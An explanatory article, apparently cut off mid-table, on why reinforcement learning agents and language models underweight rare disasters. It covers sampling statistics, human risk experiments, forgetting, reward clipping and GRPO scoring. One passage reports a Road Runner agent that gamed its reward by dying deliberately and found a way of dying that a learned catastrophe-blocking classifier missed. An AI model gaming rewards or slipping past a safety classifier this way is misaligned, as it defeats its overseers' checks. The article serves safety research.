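# Why reinforcement learning from sampled episodes underweights rare disasters, and how to correct it

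## Why a training sample can leave out a disaster

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make decisions by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, such as a simulated road, a computer network, or a conversation with a user. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number called the reward, which the designer sets high for good outcomes and low or negative for bad ones. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward.

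An episode is one complete run of the task, such as one drive or one conversation. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its actions.

Most environments involve chance, so the same policy can earn different returns in different episodes. Standard reinforcement learning therefore aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all possible episodes, weighted by their probability. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, describes this aim as an instance of maximum expected utility, the textbook rule for choosing under uncertainty. The expected return includes rare disasters at their full weight. For example, a loss of 5,000 that happens once in 1,000 episodes lowers it by 5. Disasters can be neglected in practice because the agent rarely knows the probabilities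 and has to learn from the episodes it has run.

The simplest way to learn is to keep, for each option, an estimate of its expected return, and to move that estimate part of the way towards each new return:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (return − old estimate)

If the step size is 1/n on the nth episode, the estimate is the average of the returns so far. Other algorithms keep no table of estimates and instead raise the probability of actions that preceded high returns. Either way, the policy changes in response to the returns of past episodes, so an outcome that occurred in none of them has no effect on it.

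Here, a rare disaster is an outcome with a very low probability per episode, written p, and a loss large enough to change which policy is best. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) includes a similar condition on the size of the effect in its definition, because many infrequent events hardly affect how good a policy is. Its examples are a failed link in a computer network, a gust of wind that rolls a robot over, and sudden turmoil in a market. Frank, Mannor and Precup warn that an agent that meets such events only at their natural rate may not meet them often enough to estimate its expected return accurately.

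Writers on this problem sometimes say that an agent "discounts" rare disasters, meaning that it underweights them, or acts as if they mattered less than their probability and size warrant. This is unrelated to the discount factor, which reinforcement learning commonly uses to value later rewards less. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. With a factor of 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The reduction depends on the delay, not on how rare the reward is. The agent in the following example uses no discount factor and still underweights the disaster.

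### A shortcut that usually pays

Suppose an agent has to choose between two routes. The slow route always returns 0. The shortcut returns +1, except that with probability 1/1,000 it ends in a disaster worth −5,000. The shortcut's expected return is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−5,000) = −4.001

so the agent should take the slow route. It isn't a close call, either. The two routes would be equally good if the disaster struck once in 5,001 journeys, and it strikes five times as often as that.

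The numbers are invented, but real ones can be more lopsided. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. For that company, a car that crashes more than once per 100 million miles is not worth deploying.

Now let the agent try the shortcut n times. Each journey passes without disaster with probability 1 − p. If the journeys are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance of seeing no disaster at all is

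(1 − p)ⁿ

which for small p is very nearly e^(−np). With p = 1/1,000 and 500 episodes this comes to about 61%. With 3,000 episodes it is about 5%. Running as many episodes as the disaster's average interval is less reassuring than it sounds: 1,000 episodes still miss a one-in-1,000 disaster 37% of the time.

If an agent takes the shortcut 500 times without a disaster, its average return for the shortcut is exactly +1. The returns do not vary at all, so they also lack the wide scatter that usually signals a poor estimate. By every statistic computed from those 500 returns, the shortcut looks safe and better than the slow route.

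### What a clean record supports

The same formula, read backwards, tells us how much comfort a clean record gives. Ask how large p could be before n clean episodes become a surprise, where "surprise" means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n episodes without a disaster, one can say with 95% confidence only that p, the chance of a disaster in an episode, is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and said it works well for more than 30 patients. Drug-safety staff apply it to side effects that did not appear in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating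 safety signals* explains.

For the shortcut, the rule gives the following.

| Clean episodes on the shortcut | Chance of such a record when p = 1/1,000 | Upper bound on p (95%) | Shortcut's expected return if p equals the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 0.6% | −29 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% | −14 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% | −4 |
| 15,000 | 3 in 10 million | 0.02% | about 0 |

So 500 clean episodes are compatible with an expected return anywhere between +1 and −29. The agent would need about 15,000 clean episodes before they alone could justify the shortcut.

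Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, then measured how often they still fell. The median agent of five fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after a training run of just under 300,000. Another 300,000 test episodes would have a 6.5% chance of containing no falls. So even if a test longer than the training run showed no falls, it would not rule out a failure rate of one in 110,000 at 95% confidence.

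The value 3/n is an upper bound on p, and it can be badly wrong as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%, while the single value that best fits the data is zero. Neither is much use to a radiologist who knows that the old agent harmed 0.15% of patients. Combining that knowledge with the data on the new agent gives an estimated risk of 0.022% for the next patient.

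Their other case is one author's newborn daughter, who was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using zero makes it certain that she has it. Their own estimate, which drew on what medical experts knew about the test, was 5.3%. The rule-of-three bound is supposed to be cautious, but here it put the child's risk at about a third of their estimate.

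### Right on average, wrong in most runs

The sample average is an unbiased estimate, so the average over a great many separate training runs, each with 500 journeys on the shortcut, would be very close to the true −4. But no single run gives an estimate near −4. About 61% of runs contain no disaster and give an estimate of +1, about 30% contain one and give −9, and the remaining 9% contain two or more and give −19 or worse. A developer deploys the policy from a single run, and in most runs the estimate favours the shortcut. If a million journeys on the shortcut follow, about 1,000 of them will end in disaster.

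PyApprox's *Importance Sampling for Rare Events*, a tutorial for a statistical software library, makes the same point about engineering failures: an estimator can be unbiased over infinitely many experiments and still return a useless estimate of zero in a single one. It also gives the typical relative error in estimating a probability p from n samples as 1/√(np). Estimating a one-in-1,000 probability to within 10% therefore takes about 100,000 samples, far more than it takes to see the event once.

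Counts of rare events are lopsided in this way even when the numbers are not extreme. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a source in which an event has probability 0.1. The expected count is two, and 285 people see the event exactly twice. Another 323 see it more often, and 392 see it once or never. More people see the event too rarely than too often, but the average is still two because the overcounts are larger on average than the undercounts.

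Sampling error can also make an agent too cautious. If the disaster carried a penalty of 500 instead of 5,000, the shortcut would be the better route, with an expected return of about +0.5. But an agent that tried it 200 times would have an 18% chance of meeting at least one disaster, which would lead it to reject the shortcut.

### Four faults

Bad luck in sampling is one of at least four reasons a disaster can have too little effect on a policy, and these reasons need different corrections.

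The disaster may never have been sampled, as with the agent that completed 500 journeys without one. A better way of analyzing those 500 returns won't help, because the worst return is +1 and so is the average of the worst 25. The agent needs more episodes, different episodes, or information from another source.

Even when a sample includes the disaster, it may include it too few times to outweigh everyday gains. With a loss of 1,500 instead, the shortcut's expected return is about −0.5. If each training run has 2,000 episodes, the agent will meet the disaster exactly once in 27% of runs. In those runs, the other 1,999 journeys return +1 each, so the average return is +0.25 and the agent keeps taking the shortcut despite having had the accident. Uesato and colleagues report a consistent result in their humanoid. They measured the failure rate of 50 versions of the agent, saved at intervals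 during training, and found that reliability did not improve steadily, and that the last version was not a safe choice. They attribute this to falls being too rare in training for the agent to learn to reduce them effectively.

In other cases the disaster appears often enough, but the learning rule discards its size. Suppose the training code caps every loss at −1 so that one huge loss can't destabilize learning. If a shortcut earns +1 with probability 0.999 and ends in disaster with probability 0.001, the agent learns to value it at 0.999 − 0.001 = +0.998, however large the real loss is. More episodes only bring the agent's estimate closer to this wrong value. Capping is tempting because, under the standard worst-case guarantee, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the range of possible returns. Uesato and colleagues calculate that their hypothetical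 car company would need 10¹⁶ times as many trips as it would if crash penalties stayed within the range of normal driving. A cap avoids the need for those extra trips, but it does so by changing the objective the agent optimizes.

Finally, an agent can learn about a disaster and then forget it. Many algorithms use a fixed step size, which gives recent episodes more weight than old ones. With a step size of 0.01, one disaster takes the shortcut's estimate from +1 to about −49. Each clean journey then moves the estimate one hundredth of the remaining distance back to +1, so after 390 of them it is positive again. Disasters happen once every 1,000 journeys on average, so the chance of 390 clean journeys in a row is about 68%. An agent that gives up the shortcut stops collecting the clean returns that would raise the estimate, so this agent forgets only if it still tries the shortcut now and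 then. A neural network can forget even without trying it, because the same weights serve many situations, and training on the others can change its output for this one.

A developer can usually identify the fault by checking the training record for how many times the disaster occurred, if any, what number reached the learning rule each time, and whether the policy changed afterwards and then drifted back. A fix for one fault may do nothing for another. For example, replaying old accidents helps prevent forgetting, but only if the record contains an accident.

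### Questions to ask before choosing a remedy

Frank and colleagues' correction for scarce disasters relies on four assumptions: the set of rare events is specified in advance, a simulator can raise the rate of those events, their true rate is known, and they occur independently of what the agent does. These assumptions may not hold for a different agent, so they are worth checking early.

The ways to correct for a rare disaster depend on whether anyone has identified it. If the developer knows that the shortcut crosses a weak bridge, they can penalise crossing it, forbid crossing it, or include the collapse in training. If nobody has thought of the bridge, the developer is limited to methods that search for unknown failures or make the agent cautious in general.

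A training sample can leave out a disaster because the simulator doesn't model it. Wind and friction are comparatively easy to simulate, but the response of a market, or of a person to an unusual message, is harder. If a simulator's code contains no bridge collapse, it will return +1 no matter how many episodes are run. The rule of three is falsely reassuring here because it bounds the rate of collapses in the simulator, not on real roads.

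How precisely the disaster's probability must be known depends on the margin between the routes. For the shortcut, an estimate within a factor of four of the truth is enough to pick the right route. Without outside knowledge, the data may not settle the choice, leaving it to depend on which starting assumption a person prefers. Winkler and colleagues list several that statisticians regard as neutral and show that they lead to very different estimates when no disaster has been observed. After 500 journeys without a disaster, one assumption gives the shortcut an expected return of about −9, another about −4, and a third +1.

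The probability of a disaster, p, may depend on the agent's own actions. If only storms can bring the bridge down, p stays the same whatever the agent learns. But if the agent's speed can bring it down, p can change whenever the policy changes, so a rate measured on last month's agent may be wrong for today's.

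## How people and language models weigh rare losses they learn about by experience

People also learn about risks from limited samples, and psychologists have measured how they weigh rare outcomes. A person can read the probability of an outcome, as on a drug leaflet, or learn from experiencing outcomes one at a time, as a driver does. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents who look it up read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. Doctors know the same figure, but they have also vaccinated many children, and few doctors have seen a seizure follow. If people give rare outcomes less weight when they learn from experience than when they read the probabilities, parents and doctors can disagree about the vaccine even though they know the same facts.

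To test this, Hertwig and colleagues offered 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random from the gamble behind that button. These students could press as often as they liked, for free, before choosing one button to play for real money at two cents a point. Each student faced three of the six pairs, so 25 readers and 25 samplers chose between the gambles in each pair.

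| Option with the higher average | Other option | Rare outcome | Readers choosing the higher average | Samplers choosing the higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing | 28% | 56% |
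| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

The pair most like the slow route and the shortcut was a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average. Most readers avoided it, but 72% of samplers took it. In all six pairs, the two groups differed as they would if samplers gave the rare outcome too little weight and readers gave it too much. The average difference was 36 percentage points. Psychologists call this difference between the groups the description-experience gap.

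Readers made mistakes too. Most turned down an 80% chance of winning 4 in favour of a sure 3, as if the chance of winning nothing were larger than 20%. Hertwig and colleagues called any probability of 20% or less "rare", and even their rarest outcome is 25 times as likely as the disaster on the shortcut.

A gap of 36 points is also unusually large. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* and found an average gap of 9.7 points by one measure and 13.4 by another. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a safe option and a risky one. When both options were risky, it almost disappeared on the first measure. In choices with a safe option, the gap grew as the rare outcome became rarer.

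### Feedback after a full description

The shift still occurs when people read the probability first. In a hypothetical question from 1979, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between a sure loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Only 20% took the risk. In *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, Erev, Ert and colleagues ran a version with real money, in which people chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. Participants knew the probabilities from the start. They saw no outcomes for the first five rounds, then saw the outcomes of both options from the sixth round on.

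Erev reports in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that choices split almost evenly before any feedback, with 51% going to the sure loss. After five rounds with feedback, 65% went to the risk, and in the last five rounds 64% did. The two options had the same expected loss, so neither choice was an error. But people who had read the exact probability of the loss still moved towards the risk after seeing a few rounds, and five rounds of this gamble pass without a loss 77% of the time.

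### Small samples, recent outcomes and first impressions

The simplest explanation is that people act on the outcomes they have seen, and they have seen too few. The median sampler in Haifa pressed 15 times, or about seven times per button, and 78% of samplers saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Among the 25 who faced the possible loss of 32, all 12 who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. That 46% is not far from the 36% of readers who took it, although the numbers are small.

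The pooled data support this explanation. Wulff and colleagues found that people who could stop sampling whenever they liked typically drew about 20 outcomes, and that in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible outcome. Unrepresentative samples were the largest cause of the gap, but a gap persisted when sampling error was almost entirely eliminated.

People who watch both options for 100 rounds, and see the rare loss several times, still choose as if it would not happen. Erev argues that people consult only a few of the rounds they remember, which would explain this. If an event has a probability of 5%, a random sample of 13 or fewer remembered rounds will more often than not fail to include it. Models built on this idea did best in a series of competitions to predict people's choices. This is good evidence that the idea predicts well, but weaker evidence that people actually sample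 from memory.

People may consult only the latest rounds. Rare outcomes are seldom among the last few, so a learner who favours recent outcomes will underweight them even after a long record. In Hertwig and colleagues' data, the second half of a person's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%. But Wulff and colleagues found this recency effect only when people decided for themselves when to stop drawing. If someone stops as soon as one button looks better, their final draws will agree with their choice even if they give those draws no extra weight.

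In repeated choices with full feedback, people's sensitivity to a rare outcome is lowest three rounds after it occurs, then climbs to a peak 11 to 16 rounds after it. Psychologists call this the wavy recency effect. Recency predicts instead that a rare loss should have its greatest effect immediately and then fade. Erev explains the wavy pattern by proposing that people recall earlier rounds that resembled the present one and choose whatever paid best then. Suppose a gamble pays +1 nine times in ten and loses 10 otherwise, and a person in round 64 judges resemblance by the last three payoffs. If all three were wins, about 44 earlier rounds match. If one was a loss, fewer than five match, and so few rounds will often include no loss. The gamble is therefore more likely to look profitable to this person shortly after a loss (about 60%) than after three wins (about 50%).

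A belief in patterns may also explain why people in a study by Barron and Yechiam overestimated a rare loss yet still risked it. They chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 3 and a 15% chance of losing 20, which has the same average loss. When asked, they put the chance of the large loss at about 25%. At that probability the gamble would lose 5 a round on average, yet they chose it most of the time. Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, found the same combination in three further experiments. What people say about the odds is therefore a poor guide to how much risk they will take. Szollosi, Liang and colleagues concluded that most participants, though not all, thought they could see the loss coming. Someone who thinks this can gamble in most rounds and take the sure loss when a large one seems due, without seeing any contradiction.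 Estimates came closer to 15% when the experimenters paid people only for accurate estimates and did not ask them to choose.

Early outcomes also affect later choices. In *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning*, Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein analyzed more than 200,000 choices between a safe button and a risky one that had about the same average payoff. People pressed the risky button in 47% of later rounds if their first press of it paid the higher amount, and in 31% if it paid the lower amount. The difference was still detectable in round 100. A rare loss is unlikely to occur on the first press, so most people start with a good impression of a button that carries one.

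Shteingart and colleagues estimated that first impressions could account for about 60% of the underweighting in these data, give or take 17 percentage points. They also fitted a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which moves its estimate part of the way towards each new return, to each participant. Simulated learners with ordinary starting estimates showed no lasting first impression but underweighted rare outcomes about as much as people did, so first impressions are not needed to produce the underweighting. To reproduce people's first impressions as well, the researchers had to let the first payoff from each button replace the starting estimate entirely.

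These explanations are compatible, and their relative importance probably varies by setting. Failing to see rare outcomes matters most for people who stop looking early. When people see every outcome, the explanation has to involve what they remember or expect.

### When a bad outcome teaches too much caution

Experience can also make a learner too careful. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on any stove again, even a cold one. A learner avoids an option after a bad outcome, and so never collects the evidence that would correct an overly bad impression. An overly good impression is less likely to last, because the learner keeps choosing the option and getting new evidence about it.

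The effect can be strong even when the learner has perfect memory. Suppose one button always pays 3 and the other pays 4 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.2. A learner tries each button once and from then on presses the one with the higher average so far. If the first press of the risky button pays nothing, which happens one time in five, the learner never presses it again. The same happens after a 4 followed by a 0, which brings the average down to 2. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the learner has a 75% chance of abandoning the better button for good. If it could also see what the unpressed button would have paid, the average for that button would settle near 3.2 and the learner would return to it.

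Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, had 42 students in Kyoto choose between these same two buttons 400 times, seeing only the payoff of the button they pressed. The worst outcome is also the rare one here, so underweighting it favours the risky button, while the hot stove effect favours the safe one. The students pressed the risky button 48% of the time, against 63% in an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev, and three of the 42 pressed it exactly once. Fujikawa concluded that the two tendencies were about equally strong, but that conclusion rests on comparing two groups in different laboratories, so it is suggestive at best.

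Fujikawa also notes that most of the clearest demonstrations of underweighting come from experiments that remove the hot stove effect, either by showing people the payoff of the option they didn't choose or by letting them sample freely. Shteingart and colleagues did neither. When the rare outcome was the bad one, their participants chose the risky option in only 50% of rounds, showing no preference for either option.

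The disaster on the shortcut is so rare that about 99% of learners will complete their first ten journeys without an accident. The few who have one will avoid the shortcut from then on, which is the right choice in this example.

### Language models that read a record of outcomes

A language model can respond to outcomes without any training, because its next choice can depend on a record of past payoffs in its prompt. The record doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, so its effect ends when it is removed. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The experiments below therefore test how an already trained model uses a record of outcomes, and they don't test how training on the same outcomes would change a model.

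Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested two inexpensive models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, alongside 110 people. Each player chose between two options for 100 rounds and saw both payoffs after each round. The safe option always gave 0. In one game, the risky option gained 1 with probability 0.9 and lost 10 otherwise, an average loss of 0.1 per round. In another, it lost 1 with probability 0.9 and gained 10 otherwise, an average gain of 0.1 per round. Some runs were ordinary chats, while in others every prompt restated the full history of choices and payoffs.

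| Player | Risky choices when the rare outcome was −10 | Risky choices when the rare outcome was +10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini, full history restated | 90% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full history restated | 74% | 16% |
| People | 71% | 28% |

Both models underweighted the rare outcome, usually by more than people did. The mistake had little effect on payoffs, since the options differed by only 0.1 a round, but the models and the people made it in different ways. Across four games, the models' choices matched the rule "take whatever paid more last round" 78% to 91% of the time, against 67% for people. In the game with the rare loss, following that rule means choosing the risky option in 90% of rounds. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the risky option for one round and then went back to it. People showed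 the wavy pattern. They were also more likely to switch options after a surprise, even to the option that had just lost 10.

The prompt restated the full history, so the models could have added up the payoffs and compared the averages. Horowitz and Plonsky observe that neither did. A model can therefore neglect a disaster even when the prompt includes it.

Newer models that reason before answering do much better. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models and 360 people to make one-off choices between two gambles. Each gamble was presented either as stated probabilities or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They compared the choices with those of an ideal player that always takes the higher expected payoff. The choices of three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with the ideal player's at 0.86 or more, where 1 is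 perfect agreement. Four leading conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) scored below 0.5. People scored 0.14, probably because the gambles resembled ones that psychologists use to make people depart from the ideal.

Replacing the probabilities with lists moved all seven models away from the ideal player. The shift was moderate for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. Smaller reasoning models with public weights also shifted a great deal, so training a model to reason is not enough to prevent this. Ge and colleagues compared pairs of such models that differed in their training and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning was a key difference between the two groups.

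The lists did not generally make models underweight rare outcomes, however. Ge and colleagues summarized each player's treatment of probabilities with the function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where w(p) is the weight a player in effect gives to an outcome of probability p. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is somewhat below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should. For choices based on lists, the three leading reasoning models had values of 0.99 or 1.00. The conversational models ranged from 0.72 for DeepSeek-Chat to 0.98 for Claude Haiku 4.5. At 0.72, an outcome with a 10% chance counts as if it had a 16% chance, which is overweighting. These values are rough, because the fitted function predicted the conversational models' choices poorly.

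People's value was 0.79 when they read probabilities, so a 10% chance counted as about 15%. When they read lists, the value was 0.92 and the same chance counted as about 12%. The change is in the direction of the description-experience gap, but people still overweighted the 10% chance.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why one found underweighting in language models and the other mostly did not. Horowitz and Plonsky's models saw outcomes round by round and chose according to the latest one. Ge and colleagues' models, most of them newer, read a whole list of payoffs and chose once. Neither experiment included an outcome rarer than one in ten, and even an outcome that common has a 12% chance of being absent from a list of 20 payoffs. Better reasoning corrects errors in how a model uses the outcomes it has seen, but it cannot add an outcome missing from the list.

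## What reinforcement-learning agents do when disasters are rare in training

A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data, so as it gets better at avoiding disasters, it collects fewer examples of them. It can also forget the disasters it has already encountered. Developers can detect both problems during training if they log the right measurements.

### Disasters that disappear from the sample

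In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to complete the phrase "This man is a" without offensive words. The model could add at most two tokens (words or pieces of words), so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a bad completion at any point in training. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. As the model improved, it produced fewer bad completions for training to penalise.

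The researchers then added a second model that learned to generate bad completions, and penalised the first model for those too. The first model's probability of producing a bad completion fell much further, which suggests that the standard algorithms had been limited by how few bad completions they sampled. Average reward was almost the same in every case, so a developer who tracked only the average would not have noticed the problem.

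*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar decline in the video game Pong, with a catastrophe defined as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. Early in training, the agent attempted a catastrophe in about one of every 166 observations. After it had learned to avoid catastrophes, the rate was about one in 100,000.

It is therefore useful to log the number of disasters at each stage of training. A count that falls to zero is ambiguous. The agent may have become safe, or it may fail too rarely for the sample to show it. If the count settles at a low, steady level, the disasters may be too few to outweigh everyday gains, or the agent may keep forgetting them. To distinguish these two causes, a developer can keep a set of dangerous situations and check the probability that each saved version of the policy assigns to the disastrous action.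 If the agent is forgetting, that probability falls and later rises again.

### Agents that forget

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018; first version 2016) demonstrated forgetting in a simple game. A player on a hill that slopes up to the right can step left or right. The higher it stands, the more reward it gets each turn, but if it goes over the edge, it falls and the episode ends. The researchers trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that predicts the return from each action and learns from a buffer of past steps. The DQN soon learned to avoid the edge. With more training, it collapsed into always moving right, and it kept falling periodically for as long as it kept learning.

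Once the agent avoids the edge, its new experience contains no falls, and the earlier falls eventually drop out of the buffer. The network still assigns values to positions near the edge, and in all its recent experience higher positions brought more reward. A larger penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the fall. Keeping every past step only delays the problem, since falls become an ever smaller share of the data.

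Lipton and colleagues' remedy, "intrinsic fear", is a second network that estimates the probability F that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. It learns from two permanent stores, one of states that came shortly before a catastrophe and one of safe states, and draws half of each training batch from each. The DQN then learns to predict

reward + best predicted value of the next state − λ × F(next state)

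where λ sets the size of the penalty. Because the store of dangerous states never empties, the penalty survives long periods without an accident.

On the hill, every agent with a fear network stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some agents still failed often when the fear network reacted only about five moves before the pole fell, which was too late to recover. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents with a fear network scored higher than ordinary agents but lost lives about as often.

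The penalty can also make an agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the penalty lowers average reward by at most λε. With the λ = 40 they used on the hill, an agent could lose up to 0.4 per step, out of a maximum of 1, on a task whose best policy spent 1% of its time in danger states. Intrinsic fear therefore suits disasters that a good agent can stay far from, and is less suited to their example of a robot barber, because a close shave requires working near the skin.

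They also tried a simpler fix, replaying stored catastrophes more often, but it did no better than the ordinary DQN. They mention this in passing and give no figures, so it is weak evidence against replay in general.

Saunders and colleagues wanted agents to learn without causing any catastrophes. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the agent play a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic moves. A classifier then learned to imitate the person and took over the blocking. For comparison, they let another agent continue without blocking but penalised it for each catastrophe. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win, but its catastrophe rate still levelled off above zero.

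To find out why, they counted how often the blocked agent attempted a catastrophe after it had learned Pong.

| How the agent chose its actions | Attempts per episode while still learning | Attempts per episode with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The attempts became more common when the agent always took the most probable action, so random exploration doesn't explain them. The rate fell only when learning stopped. In a regular agent that had mastered the game, the probability of the catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. Switching off learning prevents further forgetting, but it also freezes that probability at its current value, so the developer needs to check the version they keep.

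Blocking prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, an early version failed. The agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level, and after 16 million frames it found a way of dying in the top corner of the screen that the classifier did not recognise. A later version reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

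Blocking also depends on catastrophes being common while the person is watching. Saunders and colleagues needed 120 examples for Pong and collected them in about four hours. If the agent had attempted only one catastrophe per 100,000 observations, collecting them would have taken 110 days.

In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) avoided forgetting by recording disasters outside the neural network. After each disaster, their method stores the state and the action in a table and forbids that action in that state from then on. They tested it in a grid world where hidden lava appeared in about 6% of episodes. The agent never repeated a mistake, and it learned the best route. Without the table, an agent trained with the same algorithm mostly ended up barely moving, probably because it kept repeating mistakes that each carried a penalty of 1,000,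 while the reward for reaching the goal was only 10.

The method requires a limited set of distinct states, few enough catastrophes to store, and feedback that identifies the action at fault. It also doesn't account for how likely an accident is, so it would permanently rule out the shortcut after a single one. That is the right choice if the penalty for an accident is 5,000, but the wrong one if it is 500.

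Recent experiments, mostly on skills rather than disasters, confirm that agents forget. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park in four layouts, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. The PPO algorithm, which discards its experience after each update, lost the first layout as soon as training moved to the second. The SAC algorithm, which kept a buffer of a million steps, maintained its performance on the first layout until about step 1.25 million, when new data had displaced half of the old. When the layouts alternated at random, the agents learned all four about as well as they had learned each one separately, so lack of capacity did not cause the forgetting. These results make replay look more promising than Lipton and colleagues' brief test did, provided that the old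 data stay in the buffer.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying disasters. Its simulated robots had to obey a speed limit while losing and regaining limbs, or avoid tipping a coffee mug while their tasks changed. Existing methods generally failed to keep the robots within the safety limits while retaining earlier skills. But the limits applied to average behaviour, so the experiments don't show how agents handle a single rare disaster.

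### Clipped rewards

An agent that experiences and remembers a disaster can still underestimate its size if training caps large losses, a practice called reward clipping. Saunders and colleagues' Space Invaders agent used a version that turned every reward into +1 or −1, so they could not make the penalty for a catastrophe larger than what the agent could earn by playing on. In Road Runner, they instead divided every reward by 100, which preserves a disaster's size relative to everyday gains.

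A developer can test for this fault by multiplying the disaster's penalty by ten and checking how much the number that reaches the learning rule changes. If it barely changes, training is discarding the size of the penalty.

### Group-normalised training of language models

The most common training method for which this test would fail may be Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1-Zero. The language model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and GRPO scores each attempt against the rest of the group:

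score = (return − average return of the group) / standard deviation of the group's returns

The standard deviation measures how widely the returns are spread. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely.

The following example is calculated from this formula, not taken from an experiment. Suppose a language model takes the slow route in four of its eight attempts and the shortcut in the other four. If there is no disaster, the shortcut attempts return +1 and the slow ones return 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the shortcut attempts score +1 and the slow ones score −1. If one shortcut attempt ends in disaster, the average drops to about −625 and the standard deviation rises to about 1,654. The disaster then scores −4,375 / 1,654 = −2.65, and the other seven attempts score about +0.38 each, whichever route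 they took.

| Scoring rule | Outcome in the group | Share of groups | Clean shortcut | Disaster | Slow route | Total for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No disaster | 99.6% | +1 | none | −1 | +4 |
| GRPO | One disaster | 0.4% | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.38 | −1.51 |
| No division | No disaster | 99.6% | +0.5 | none | −0.5 | +2 |
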